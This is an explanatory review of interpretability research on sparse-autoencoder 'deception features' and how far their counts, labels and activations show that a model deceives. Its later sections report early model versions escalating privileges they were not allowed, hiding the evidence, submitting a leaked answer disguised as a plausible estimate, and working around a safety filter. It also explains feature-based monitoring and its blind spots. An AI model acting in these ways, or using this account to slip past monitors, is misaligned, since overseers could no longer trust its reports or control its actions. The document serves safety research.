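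In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features reappeared across runs. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Unstable features were active on fewer tokens (0.18 per cent, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones), and their labels more often described word fragments or punctuation. This suggests that a broad deception feature is more likely to reappear than a narrow one, although the researchers did not look at deception separately.

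Two dictionaries can share few deception features and still contain similar numbers of them. Suppose a model could give rise to 400 different deception features, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of appearing in any one dictionary. The expected number per dictionary is 120, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 9$. The difference between two dictionaries has a standard deviation of about 13, so one could easily have 20 more deception features than the other, even though both describe the same model. These numbers are invented, but researchers could measure the real variation by training several SAEs on each model. Without that measurement, they cannot interpret a modest difference between two models.

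### Larger models

Nobody appears to have published a controlled count of deception features across models of different sizes. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, which describes inducing 20 chat models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters to lie knowingly. The models' internal representation of the lie developed in three stages, and a model's progress through the third stage predicted whether it was capable of deception. This is evidence that models differ in how they represent lies, but the experiment did not count SAE features.

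A larger model would plausibly have more deception features. It predicts text better, so it presumably distinguishes more kinds of lie, and a large enough dictionary could have features for those distinctions. But the frequency threshold doesn't include model size. If it holds across models, two dictionaries with the same number of alive features should have similar numbers of deception features, except where the smaller model doesn't represent a concept at all. Templeton and colleagues measured the threshold on only one model, so we don't yet know which effect is larger.

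Simply counting deception features would almost certainly give a higher number for the larger model, because researchers often set the size of a dictionary as a multiple of the length of the activity vector, which is longer in larger models. Paulo and Belrose used a multiple of 36 in one comparison. With that multiple, a model whose activity vector has 1,000 entries gets 36,000 features, and one with 4,000 gets 144,000. If deception concepts followed the 1/*r* pattern in the earlier example and the same share of features were alive in both dictionaries, the second would have four times as many deception features just because of how the researchers set its size.

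Several other things usually differ as well:

| What differs | How it can change the number of deception features |
|---|---|
| Layer | Some layers have more abstract features than others. |
| SAE training text | Text with few lies in it leaves more deception concepts below the threshold. |
| Sparsity | Sparser SAEs have more splitting and absorption. |
| Training method | Some methods leave far fewer dead features. |
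| Labelling model | One labeller may write "concealed motives" where another writes "dialogue in crime fiction". |
| Search effort | Researchers who try more prompts find more features. |

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides SAEs for every layer of the Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, but only for layers 0 to 8 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there. A comparison that used middle layers for the smaller Qwen3 models and early layers for the largest could therefore find fewer deception features in the largest because of the layers chosen, not its size. He and colleagues also trained their SAEs on educational web text, which probably contains less betrayal than fiction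 does.

Sparsity also affects which features an SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes tests on artificial data with 50 known features, of which an average of 11 were active at a time. An SAE that also averaged 11 active features recovered the true features exactly. With too few active features, the SAE mixed features that tended to occur together, and with too many it also learned mixtures. Nobody knows the right number for a real model. If lying often occurs alongside courtrooms, a poorly chosen sparsity could mix some lying into a courtroom feature, or the reverse. The effect on the total number of deception features is hard to predict.

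Dictionaries of the same nominal size can have very different numbers of alive features, depending on how they are trained. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) constrained each feature's encoder weights to fit its decoder direction, and reduced the share of dead features from about 20 per cent to near zero in dictionaries of 4,096 features. If a similar change revived all the dead features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary, the number of deception features in the invented example would rise from about 120 to about 335.

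Search effort is hard to equalise. A fair count requires labelling every alive feature, or at least a random sample. But if ten features in a million concern deception, a sample of 100,000 would contain one on average. A sample of a million would contain ten, give or take about three, which is precise enough to detect only the largest differences between models. Labelling all 12 million alive features would remove the sampling error, but even one mistake per 100,000 labels could add 120 false deception features to the 120 real ones.

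If a larger model still had more deception features after researchers had accounted for all of this, the most likely explanation would be that it understands deception in more detail, as we would expect of any more capable model. It might also be better at deceiving people, but neither greater understanding nor greater skill would show whether it was more inclined to deceive.

### Correcting the count

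The simplest correction is to compare dictionaries with the same number of alive features, not just the same nominal size. The training text, sparsity and training method also have to match, and the layers should be at comparable depths. But one model might have more deception features than another at one dictionary size and fewer at a different size. Since there is no correct size, researchers would need to compare the models at several.

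Researchers can apply a single dictionary to two versions of the same model, such as one before and one after fine-tuning, as long as it reconstructs the activations of both well. The number of deception features is then the same for both, so researchers only need to compare how each version uses them.

Another correction is to compare the number of deception features with the number for neutral concepts of similar frequency and breadth, such as weddings or apologies. Suppose one model has 10 deception features and 50 wedding features, and another, with a much larger dictionary, has 120 and 600. The ratio is 0.2 in both, so the second model has no excess of deception features relative to the first. If it had 180 deception features, the ratio would be 0.3, and something other than dictionary size would have to explain the difference.

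Comparing the number of deception features with the number for a matched concept, such as weddings, is probably the best option for models of different sizes, because many of the distortions affect both counts. The similar thresholds for elements, cities, animals and foods are some reason to think it would work. But matching the concepts would be difficult. If wedding concepts became rare more quickly than deception concepts, the ratio would still change with dictionary size. Deception also comes up in a wide range of subjects, including money, war, medicine and marriage. In the toy model, features split where concepts occur together, so deception might split into more features than an equally common concept with fewer connections.

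Even a perfectly measured excess might be harmless, since it could come from safety training that teaches a model to recognise fraud.

The third correction is to measure each family of split features together. Leask and colleagues link features in two dictionaries when their directions are similar enough, and treat each connected group as a family. San Francisco would then count as one family, whether it had one feature or eleven. But a larger dictionary would still add new families, as it did with earthquakes. The result also depends on the similarity threshold. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but needed 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

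Researchers could go further and measure the combined activity of the whole family of deception features instead of counting them. This measure would be much less sensitive to dictionary size. In the toy model, the single lying feature was active on 2 per cent of tokens. It then split into one feature for lying about money and another for lying about anything else, each active on 1 per cent of tokens. The number of features doubled, but their combined activity stayed at 2 per cent.

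The research on random seeds supports this approach. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the unstable features from different runs together covered much the same subspace (the set of directions that can be built by combining them). Different SAEs seem to divide the same region of the model's activity differently. A family of deception features might therefore be reproducible even if most of its members are not, and researchers could also intervene on the whole family.

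To do this well, they would have to choose the members by direction as well as by label. Otherwise they would leave out features, like the "invoices" one, that had absorbed part of the concept. Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs should make this easier. Their method trains several dictionaries of increasing size, one inside another, and requires each to rebuild the activity without using the features outside it. The smaller dictionaries therefore have to keep general features such as "female words". In tests on Gemma 2 2B, this greatly reduced absorption but also slightly reduced accuracy.

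## What the label on a feature establishes

To count the deception features in a dictionary of millions, researchers have to rely on labels to identify them. A label can accurately describe the few texts it was based on but poorly describe what the feature responds to in other texts.

### Making and scoring a label

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

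1. Run a large body of text through the model and collect up to 15 passages on which the feature is strongest.
2. Show them to another language model (here GPT-4o-mini), which writes the label.
3. Assemble 100 test passages: 50 on which the feature is active, at varying strengths, and 50 random ones on which it is not.
4. Give the label and the passages to a separate GPT-4o-mini, which predicts from the label whether the feature is active on each passage.
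5. Score the label by the share of correct predictions. Guessing would score about 0.5.

Other labelling systems also account for how strongly a feature activates. Clerp, a system from an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, predicts a feature's activations from its label and scores the label by how well the predictions correlate with the actual activations.

Random passages are an easy test of a label. Suppose a feature responds to courtroom dialogue but is labeled "people lying under oath" because several of the passages that activate it most strongly came from perjury trials. Few random passages from the web involve courtrooms, so the wrong label would probably still score well. A harder test would include honest testimony and lies told outside court.

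Templeton and colleagues ran this kind of test by hand on a feature for errors in code. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme. It was inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero, so it was not limited to typos in code. They settled on the description "a broad variety of errors in code" after each test had eliminated another description that fitted the earlier examples equally well.

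### Specificity and sensitivity

A label can fail in two ways. The feature may be active when the concept is absent, or inactive when the concept is present. Interpretability researchers measure these with two probabilities:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{feature active})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature active} \mid \text{concept present})$$

(In statistics, the first is usually called precision, and "specificity" means something else.)

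Claims about deception need both specificity and sensitivity. Suppose a model misleads its user in 100 of 10,000 conversations. One feature is active in 25 conversations, 20 of them deceptive. Its specificity is 80 per cent, so a conversation in which it is active is usually deceptive. But its sensitivity is 20 per cent, so anyone who took its inactivity as a sign of honesty would miss 80 deceptive conversations. Another feature is active in 2,000 conversations, including 95 of the deceptive ones. It misses only five deceptive conversations, but about 19 in 20 of the conversations it flags are not deceptive.

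A feature needs high specificity for its activation to be evidence that a model is deceiving someone, and high sensitivity for its inactivity to be evidence that the model is not. To compare two models, the feature's specificity and sensitivity must be similar in both. Otherwise the feature could be active more often in one model only because it is better at detecting the kind of lies that model tells.

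A label can get a high score on the usual test even if the feature is inactive on most of the passages that fit the label. Suppose a label is tested on 50 passages where the feature is active and 50 where it is inactive, and gets five wrong in each group, for a score of 0.9. Suppose also that the feature is active in one passage in every 1,000. In 100,000 passages, it would be active in 100, and 90 of those would fit the label. But 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive passages would fit the label too, so the feature would be active on less than 1 per cent of the passages that fit. Even a perfect score on 50 random passages is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 per cent, which is high enough to cause the same problem.

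Templeton and colleagues measured specificity directly for four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations fitted the labels very well, and weaker ones fitted less well. The researchers chose these features for their straightforward meanings, and none concerned deception. They say more abstract features are harder to assess this way.

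*Scaling Monosemanticity* found sensitivity harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased sample of text that contains the concept. The basic check was to run the first sentence of the Golden Gate Bridge's Wikipedia article through the model in several languages, and the bridge feature was strongly active in all of them. There is no standard example of a lie to use in a comparable check for deception.

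Two months later, Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024) tried a more systematic method in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, on the Transformer Circuits Thread. For each of the same four concepts, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the relevance of 160,000 snippets of ordinary text from 0 to 10. They kept snippets rated 9 or above and checked whether the feature was active anywhere in them. Too few snippets were about the Golden Gate Bridge to use, and the features for the other three concepts were mostly inactive. For example, the brain sciences feature was inactive on a passage about nerve fibres failing to grow through scar tissue, which Claude had rated 10.

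*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* reports more favourable results, using a method that does not rely on labels. A language model is given 15 passages that activate a feature and writes ten similar ones. The sensitivity score is the share of new passages that also activate the feature. The average was still 0.85 to 0.87 in the widest dictionaries, which have 1 million features. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Human raters judged 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate such well-labelled features to be indistinguishable from the real examples, so poor writing does not explain most of the failures.

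The two results are compatible if features respond reliably to something narrower than their labels describe. Turner and colleagues tested each feature against its label as a reader would understand it, while *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tested each feature against close imitations of its own examples. In preliminary trials for the second experiment, passages were less likely to activate the feature when the model writing them was given an automatically generated label as well as the examples, apparently because some labels were too general.

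A feature labelled "people deceiving others" may reliably detect one kind of deception, such as confidence tricks in crime fiction, and miss other kinds. Other features may cover some of the gaps. An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but are active in different contexts. Turner and colleagues found such complementary features for brain science, but combining them did not account for every clear instance of the concept.

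The sensitivity scores may also overstate how sensitive deception features are. The experiment excluded features that were active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens, and features that often became inactive when their examples were shortened to about 20 tokens. In the widest dictionaries, these filters removed 79 per cent of the features. A feature for a character's long-hidden intentions could easily fail both, because it may be rarely active and depend on much earlier text.

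### Naming a feature after its strongest examples

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online response to the Claude 3 Sonnet results, objects to naming features after the texts that activate them most strongly. Judging by eye from Anthropic's graph, it estimates that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits fewer than 10 per cent of that feature's activations, and that in the median case the text is unrelated to the bridge. The label describes the feature only when it is very strongly active. An AI that shut down whenever its "code error" feature was active would therefore shut down far too often.

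A commenter replies that activations should be weighted by strength, because removing weak ones affects the model's predictions less. For example, suppose a feature has 100 activations. Ten have a strength of 10 and fit the label, and 90 have a strength of 1 and do not. The label fits 10 per cent of the activations but 53 per cent of their total strength (100 of 190 units). Templeton and colleagues also argue that the strongest activations affect behaviour most, and that very weak ones probably mean little.

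The reply is reasonable if the question is what the feature mainly does, but it doesn't justify claims about how often a feature is active. In the example, counting every activation above zero would give 100 instances of deception when there were ten. Setting the threshold at 5 would fix this but would miss any lie that activated the feature only weakly. The same commenter points out that several other features, each weakly active, could together represent deception.

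The strongest examples for the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet are more ordinary than their labels suggest. "Treacherous turns" is a term from AI safety, but Templeton and colleagues' examples for that feature include a company that changes its behaviour after an acquisition, a platform that introduces advertisements once it is dominant, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession. The feature for influence and manipulation activates strongly on advice about staying on your boss's radar. The examples for secrecy include someone who might have helped a synagogue under a pseudonym. A labeller who had never read about AI risk might have called these features "bait and switch", "getting on someone's good side" and "discretion", and the last two would probably not have appeared on a list of deception features.

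These examples came from the text used to train the SAEs, which contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. The labeled passages were therefore about people, companies and fictional characters, and could not have included Claude misleading a user in an ordinary chat. The labels alone are not evidence that the features respond to that kind of deception. They might, since Templeton and colleagues found that features from SAEs trained only on text also responded to images, and that many responded to both discussions of a concept and instances of it.

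### Five meanings of a deception label

"Deception" could describe a feature that responds to any of the following. The texts are invented.

| What the feature responds to | Example | Bearing on the model's disposition |
|---|---|---|
| The word | "The dictionary lists *deceit* between *decay* and *decent*." | None |
| The topic | "Psychologists have tested how well juries can spot a liar." | None |
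| A character's lie | Martin wiped the mud off his shoes. "I've been at home all evening," he said. | None by itself |
| Suspicion of someone else | "That email isn't from your bank. The address is misspelled, so don't click the link." | Slight, and possibly reassuring |
| The model's own intention to mislead | "Three tests failed. If I report that, they'll retrain me, so I'll say they all passed." | Direct, if the model wrote it as its own plan |

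A feature that responded to Martin's lie would be more sophisticated than one that responded to the word "deceit", because the passage never mentions lying and the model has to infer it from the mud. But a model needs to make inferences like this to understand crime fiction, so this is still a fact about what the model represents. A feature for suspicion could be reassuring for the same reason as the scam-email feature described earlier.

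Only the last kind of feature bears directly on whether the model tends to deceive, and a single activation would be evidence of one attempt rather than a stable tendency. This kind of feature cannot be identified from the wording of the text it activates on. In a novel about a scheming robot, the sentence about the failed tests would be a character's lie rather than the model's own. The model might also leave its plan out of its written reasoning and report only "All tests passed", which contains no sign of deception.

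None of the eleven Claude 3 Sonnet labels listed earlier mentions the model. Most concern characters or topics, and "seeming benign but being dangerous underneath" is closest to suspicion. If models represent themselves much as they represent other characters, a feature for characters' lies could also be active when the model lies. But its activity would be evidence of the model's intention only if other evidence showed that the lie was the model's.

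### Testing labels by inserting words

In the experiment on supposed reasoning features mentioned earlier, Ma and colleagues followed five steps:

1. Take 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning and 1,000 of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long. Record every feature's highest strength in each passage.
2. Rank the features by how much stronger they are on reasoning, and keep the top 100 as candidates.
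3. For each candidate, find the words and short phrases on which it is strongest in the reasoning text.
4. Insert a few of these into the web text. The researchers tried several ways of doing this, such as adding three tokens at the beginning, scattering them through the passage, or inserting them along with the words that usually precede them.
5. Measure how much stronger the feature becomes, and classify it by the largest effect from any of these methods.

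They measured the change with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. A *d* of at least 0.8 counted as a large effect, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium and 0.2 to 0.5 as small. They repeated the experiment in 22 configurations of model, layer and reasoning text. The range given earlier, 45 to 90 per cent, includes every candidate with at least a small effect.

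A small effect is weak evidence that a few words explain a feature. If activation strengths were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that a random altered passage activated the feature more strongly than a random unaltered one only about 56 per cent of the time. Large effects were less common, appearing in 23 to 66 of the 100 candidates across the 14 configurations that used Gemma 3 models and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Many supposed reasoning features therefore respond mostly to particular words, but "45 to 90 per cent" overstates how many.

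The researchers then examined 248 of the candidates that had shown no meaningful effect. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each one responded to and looked for evidence that it did not track reasoning. It had up to ten rounds to write passages without reasoning that activated the feature to at least half its maximum on the reasoning text, and to paraphrase reasoning passages so that activation fell below 5 per cent of that maximum. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down".

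This standard is very demanding because Gemini was searching for exceptions, so a feature could be right about nearly all ordinary text and still fail. The result shows that these features are not always reliable detectors of reasoning, but it does not show how often they would be wrong in normal use. Ma and colleagues also note that the model could represent reasoning across many features, which their tests of single features would not detect.

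They offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour words over the behaviour that accompanies them. Suppose reasoning always comes with one fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and otherwise varies a great deal. If the dictionary's directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty λ reduces the strength along each direction by λ/2, stopping at zero:

$$z_i = \max\left(h_i - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right)$$

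Here $h_i$ is the (positive) amount of activity along direction *i*, and $z_i$ is the strength the SAE gives it. Suppose the cue has an activity of 1, and the rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 directions with an activity of 0.1 each. Both parts have the same total squared size, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. With λ at 0.2, the SAE gives the cue a strength of 0.9 and the other 100 directions a strength of zero, so it loses the rest of the reasoning.

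This model is deliberately simple, and a real SAE could learn a new direction for a common combination of the other 100. But deception seems to fit the model's assumptions quite well. People can mislead someone in many different ways, while words like "secretly" and "pretended" recur in stories about deception.

### Applying the test to deception features

Ma and colleagues did not test deception features, but their method would need only a few changes:

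1. Collect passages in which someone deceives someone else, and passages on similar subjects in which everyone is honest. Take the features with the largest difference, along with any that already have a deception label.
2. Find the words on which each feature is strongest, which might include "secretly", "pretended" and "behind her back".
3. Insert those words into recipes, bus timetables and gardening columns. A large increase in strength would suggest that the feature mainly responds to the words.
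4. For the remaining features, write honest passages in the style of a spy thriller, and rewrite deceptive passages without the usual vocabulary. A feature for characters' lies should be inactive on an honest spy and active on Martin and his muddy shoes.
5. To look for the model's own intention, give the model a log of test results and ask it to report them to its developers. Compare cases where the tests passed with cases where they failed and the model knowingly reported that they had passed.

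In the last step, the report could be the same three words, "All tests passed", in both cases. The logs would still differ, so a feature might respond to the failures rather than the lie. The comparison therefore also needs cases where the tests failed and the model admitted it, and cases where the model misread the log and gave a false report by mistake. A feature that was active only when the model knew about the failures and hid them would be a much better candidate for the fifth meaning than any feature identified by its label alone.

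This test would also reveal features labelled as deception that stayed inactive while the model lied. Steering is another check on labels, but it tests what a feature can cause rather than what activates it.

### Labels from partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether good label scores show that an SAE has found features the model really uses. They trained ordinary SAEs on activity from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, then compared them with versions in which part of the SAE was random:

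- In one version, the decoder directions were random and never changed.
- In another, the directions began at random and could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.
- In the third, the encoder weights were random and never changed, so training could adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The researchers labelled 200 randomly chosen live features from each. With one type of SAE, labels scored 0.88 on average in the second version and 0.90 in the fully trained SAE. Some features in the partly random dictionaries also had quite abstract labels, such as words expressing kindness and positive traits. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that training has found the right directions.

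But the near-tie is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because a label describes when a feature is active. That depends on the encoder, and the first two versions had fully trained encoders. The third version is the better comparison, and it did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7. In a dictionary the size of the one used for Gemma (73,728 features), that would still be about 22,000 features, and a directed search through them might well find several with plausible deception labels.

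A second experiment used artificial activity vectors built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE trained on these vectors each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best found 43 per cent. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. If real models are similar, an SAE could have convincing labels and good reconstruction and still lack a feature for a rare kind of deception.

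Neither experiment implies that labels are false. A label on a feature with a random encoder can correctly predict when that feature is active, because the language model is not random and its activity carries information about the text. But the label cannot establish that the model uses the feature's direction for anything. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

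Their method can also serve as a control for deception features. Researchers could train an SAE with a random encoder on the same model, label its features the same way, and count the deception labels. If that SAE had 30 features labeled as deception-related and the fully trained one had 40, the label on any one of the 40 would be very weak evidence that training had found a direction the model uses to represent deception.

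## What it shows when a deception feature is active, and how often

A deception feature can be active for many reasons, even if its label is accurate. For example, the prompt might contain a scam email, or the model might be lying in its own report. Finding the feature active while the model lies would be much better evidence about the model than finding that the feature exists.

### Two cover-ups by Claude Mythos Preview

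The strongest case for treating activation as evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. The card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes which SAE features were active when early versions misbehaved. In rare cases, these versions broke a rule and then hid what they had done. Researchers examined two of these cases, both from coding sessions inside the company.

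In one session, the model lacked permission to edit some files, and it found a way to gain privileges it was not supposed to have. It called part of its approach "sneaky". It designed the workaround to remove itself after use, and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Anthropic accepts that this explanation is technically plausible. But a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that triggered the workaround, and features for strategic manipulation were active as it cleaned up.

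In the other session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing this, and widened the confidence interval to look less suspicious. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it chose the interval.

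The database session is especially useful because the model was doing the same task before and after the leak. A feature that responded only to databases or statistics would therefore have been active in both periods.

The features' inactivity during the search also suggests that the model did find the answer by accident. The strength of this evidence depends on the features' sensitivity. Suppose they would be active in 80 per cent of deliberate searches for a forbidden answer and in 5 per cent of searches that find one by accident. Inactivity would then be about 4.8 times as likely if the discovery was accidental (0.95 / 0.20). If the features would be active in only 20 per cent of deliberate searches, the ratio would fall to about 1.2 (0.95 / 0.80), and inactivity would be very weak evidence of an accident.

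Researchers learned more from the features in the permissions session. In the database session, the model wrote in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a reader could already see that it was managing appearances. In the permissions session, it gave an innocent reason for removing the evidence, and the active features were grounds for doubting that reason.

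Anthropic found supporting evidence with an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe in words the internal activity at one token. It described the clean-up in the permissions session as a way to avoid detection. However, a verbaliser's descriptions can include made-up details, and they are based on the same internal activity that the SAE reads, so the two pieces of evidence are not fully independent.

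These sessions are good evidence that early versions of the model concealed something on two occasions, but they do not establish a rate or a stable tendency. Anthropic has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version.

### How the monitoring worked

Researchers also used SAE features to search for problems while the model was still in training. The procedure had six steps:

1. Build pairs of texts that differ in whether a concept is present, and use them to find features for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and distress. The researchers later added features they had noticed in individual transcripts.
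2. Sample transcripts from post-training at intervals.
3. Record each feature's highest strength anywhere in each transcript.
4. Flag the transcript if that strength is in the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
5. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into clusters, and discard the clusters where the feature was active for uninteresting reasons.
6. Filter the rest for worrying behaviour and read the worst clusters by hand.

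Features sometimes activated strongly for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. So a deception feature can activate at least as strongly as it does in 99% of transcripts without the model deceiving anyone.

Because the threshold is set at the 99th percentile, each feature will flag about 1 per cent of new transcripts if they resemble the calibration set, even when the model never deceives anybody. The flags help reviewers choose which transcripts to read, but the number of flags is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves.

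Reading the flagged transcripts turned up real problems. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files about how its task would be scored, and the model eventually found the grading criteria. In another, features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active while the model worked around the limits of its tools.

A third case is harder to judge. The task required deleting some files, but a bug in the training scenario had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active while the model considered doing this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones.

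The company sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, but it never used feature activity as a direct training signal. Doing so could have made the features less trustworthy, because a model trained to keep its deception features inactive might learn to deceive in ways they do not detect, rather than learn to be honest.

Anthropic used the same procedure for Claude Opus 4.7. By June 2026, it was also monitoring for unspoken awareness of being graded and for the model's internal motives for stopping tasks early. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that interpretability work indicates Mythos 5 is aware that its occasional reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. This claim is about knowingly breaking rules, which a model can do without deceiving anyone.

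### What the active features respond to

A feature can be active because of what the model is doing but give little evidence of why the model is doing it. In another session with an early version of Mythos Preview, a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned to leave a place in the script where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active while the model wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of them.

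The activation verbaliser's output suggested a more innocent explanation, that the model saw the task as legitimate and thought it right to leave the choice to the user. Anthropic reads the two results as compatible because the features indicated that the model was getting round a check, but not that it believed this was wrong. When the filter caught the workaround too, the model stopped and wrote a clean script.

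The secrecy features might activate both in a model that thinks it has found an acceptable compromise and in one that knows its developers would object and hopes they won't notice. Only the second model has the kind of misaligned disposition that the features are supposed to reveal.

Features can also be active because of what people usually write about a subject. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that asking Claude 3 Sonnet innocent questions about itself activated a feature for AI that threatens humanity. Stories about AI often include such threats, so a model asked about its own nature will plausibly draw on the idea, and might even do so to explain that it is harmless. The feature's activity is therefore weak evidence that the model has threatening goals.

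Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, raises a related doubt about emotion vectors, another kind of internal signal from Mythos Preview. Researchers derive these directions from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. In tests where the model kept failing, a signal for desperation rose, then dropped when the model found a way to cheat. This could mean that something like desperation drove the model to cheat, but Peiris suggests that the signal may instead have tracked the situation of running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction derived from emotional stories would pick them up. On this reading, the signal dropped because finding a path, legitimate or not, changed the model's situation.

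Peiris points out that Anthropic published SAE results for the two cover-ups but no emotion results, and proposes running the emotion probes on both. If the probe readings stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion vectors can't measure whatever matters most in these episodes. The permissions session would be a particularly clean test, because the verbaliser's output described mounting excitement as the model built its workaround but was purely strategic as the model hid it. Peiris expects the emotion signals to persist through both phases if the emotions drive behaviour, and to fade once the concealment begins if they are only a by-product of the situation.

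In a simpler test that needs no new transcripts, researchers could measure the cosine similarity between each concealment feature and the emotion vectors. Anthropic did this with a feature for unsafe and risky code. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, and the top three had similarities of about 0.13. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01, so 0.13 is unlikely to be chance. But the overlap is small, because a single direction with that similarity accounts for only about 1.7 per cent (0.13²) of the feature's squared length.

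Peiris writes about emotion vectors and treats SAE features as a possible way to see what those vectors miss, but her argument suggests a similar doubt about deception features. A feature for "avoiding suspicion" might activate whenever an agent has broken a rule and someone could find out, whether the agent then hides the violation or admits it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the feature is active in 80 per cent of sessions where the model conceals a violation, 60 per cent of sessions where it commits the same violation and admits it, and 2 per cent of ordinary sessions. Activity then has a likelihood ratio of 40 in favour of concealment over ordinary behaviour, but only 1.3 in favour of concealment over an admitted violation. The published analysis of the database session compared the model before and after it saw the answer. A session in which the model saw the answer and disclosed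 that it had would show whether the features track the choice to conceal or only the awkward position of having seen the answer.

### Strategic lies in the Secret Agenda study

The Mythos Preview sessions show that deception features can be active when a model conceals something, but not how often they stay inactive when a model lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that most features with deception labels were inactive when models were lying.

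The researchers adapted the board game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret factions. They wrote a transcript of the first five rounds and had the model play the sixth. The model is the hidden leader of the Fascist side and wins if the other players elect it president. Two players demand to know which side it is on. The game has an unenforced law against lying in speeches, and a truthful answer would probably lose the model the game.

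All 38 models tested lied at least once, although Grok 3 did so in only 2 of 10 trials. When the researchers replaced the political parties with snails and slugs, all six models they tested also lied at least once.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined a version of Google's Gemma 2 with a public SAE, choosing features by searching the labels for words such as "deception", "manipulation" and "falsehood". Features for deception and betrayal, for deception and manipulation, for falsehoods in political speech, and for misinformation in the news were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The researchers found much the same with examples of a simulated stockbroker concealing insider trading, but those examples came from earlier experiments with GPT-4, so that test showed whether Gemma's features responded to another model's lies.

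This is evidence against the labels even if the models were only playing a part, because a feature that responds to characters' lies should be active when the model writes a lying character's speech. As in the earlier sensitivity tests, the features probably respond to something narrower than their labels suggest, such as news stories about deceit. The result is less certain because an appendix to the paper describes two of the supposedly inactive features as "consistently flagged", which could refer to either the label search or activity.

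The researchers next tried to stop the lying by steering Llama 3.3 70B. They adjusted more than 100 features by hand, on a scale from −1 (completely suppressed) to +1 (maximised). The model, which was secretly the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail, including when they turned a feature for tactical deception and misdirection all the way up or all the way down. Steering did work for simpler subjects; for instance, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

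There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie, but it also made the model's writing badly incoherent. Turning up a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies. Only one feature, for people falling for deception or trickery, could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that the features for strategic deception may be so closely tied to the model's ability to play the game that suppressing them breaks both the deception and that ability. If so, they may have found the right features in some of the cases where the model's answers were incoherent.

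On a second task, the researchers ignored feature labels and looked at SAE activity as a whole. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, then compared the responses in which it made the trade with those in which it refused. They averaged each feature's activity over each group and selected the features whose averages differed most. In plots of the activity from two SAEs, the groups separated fairly clearly.

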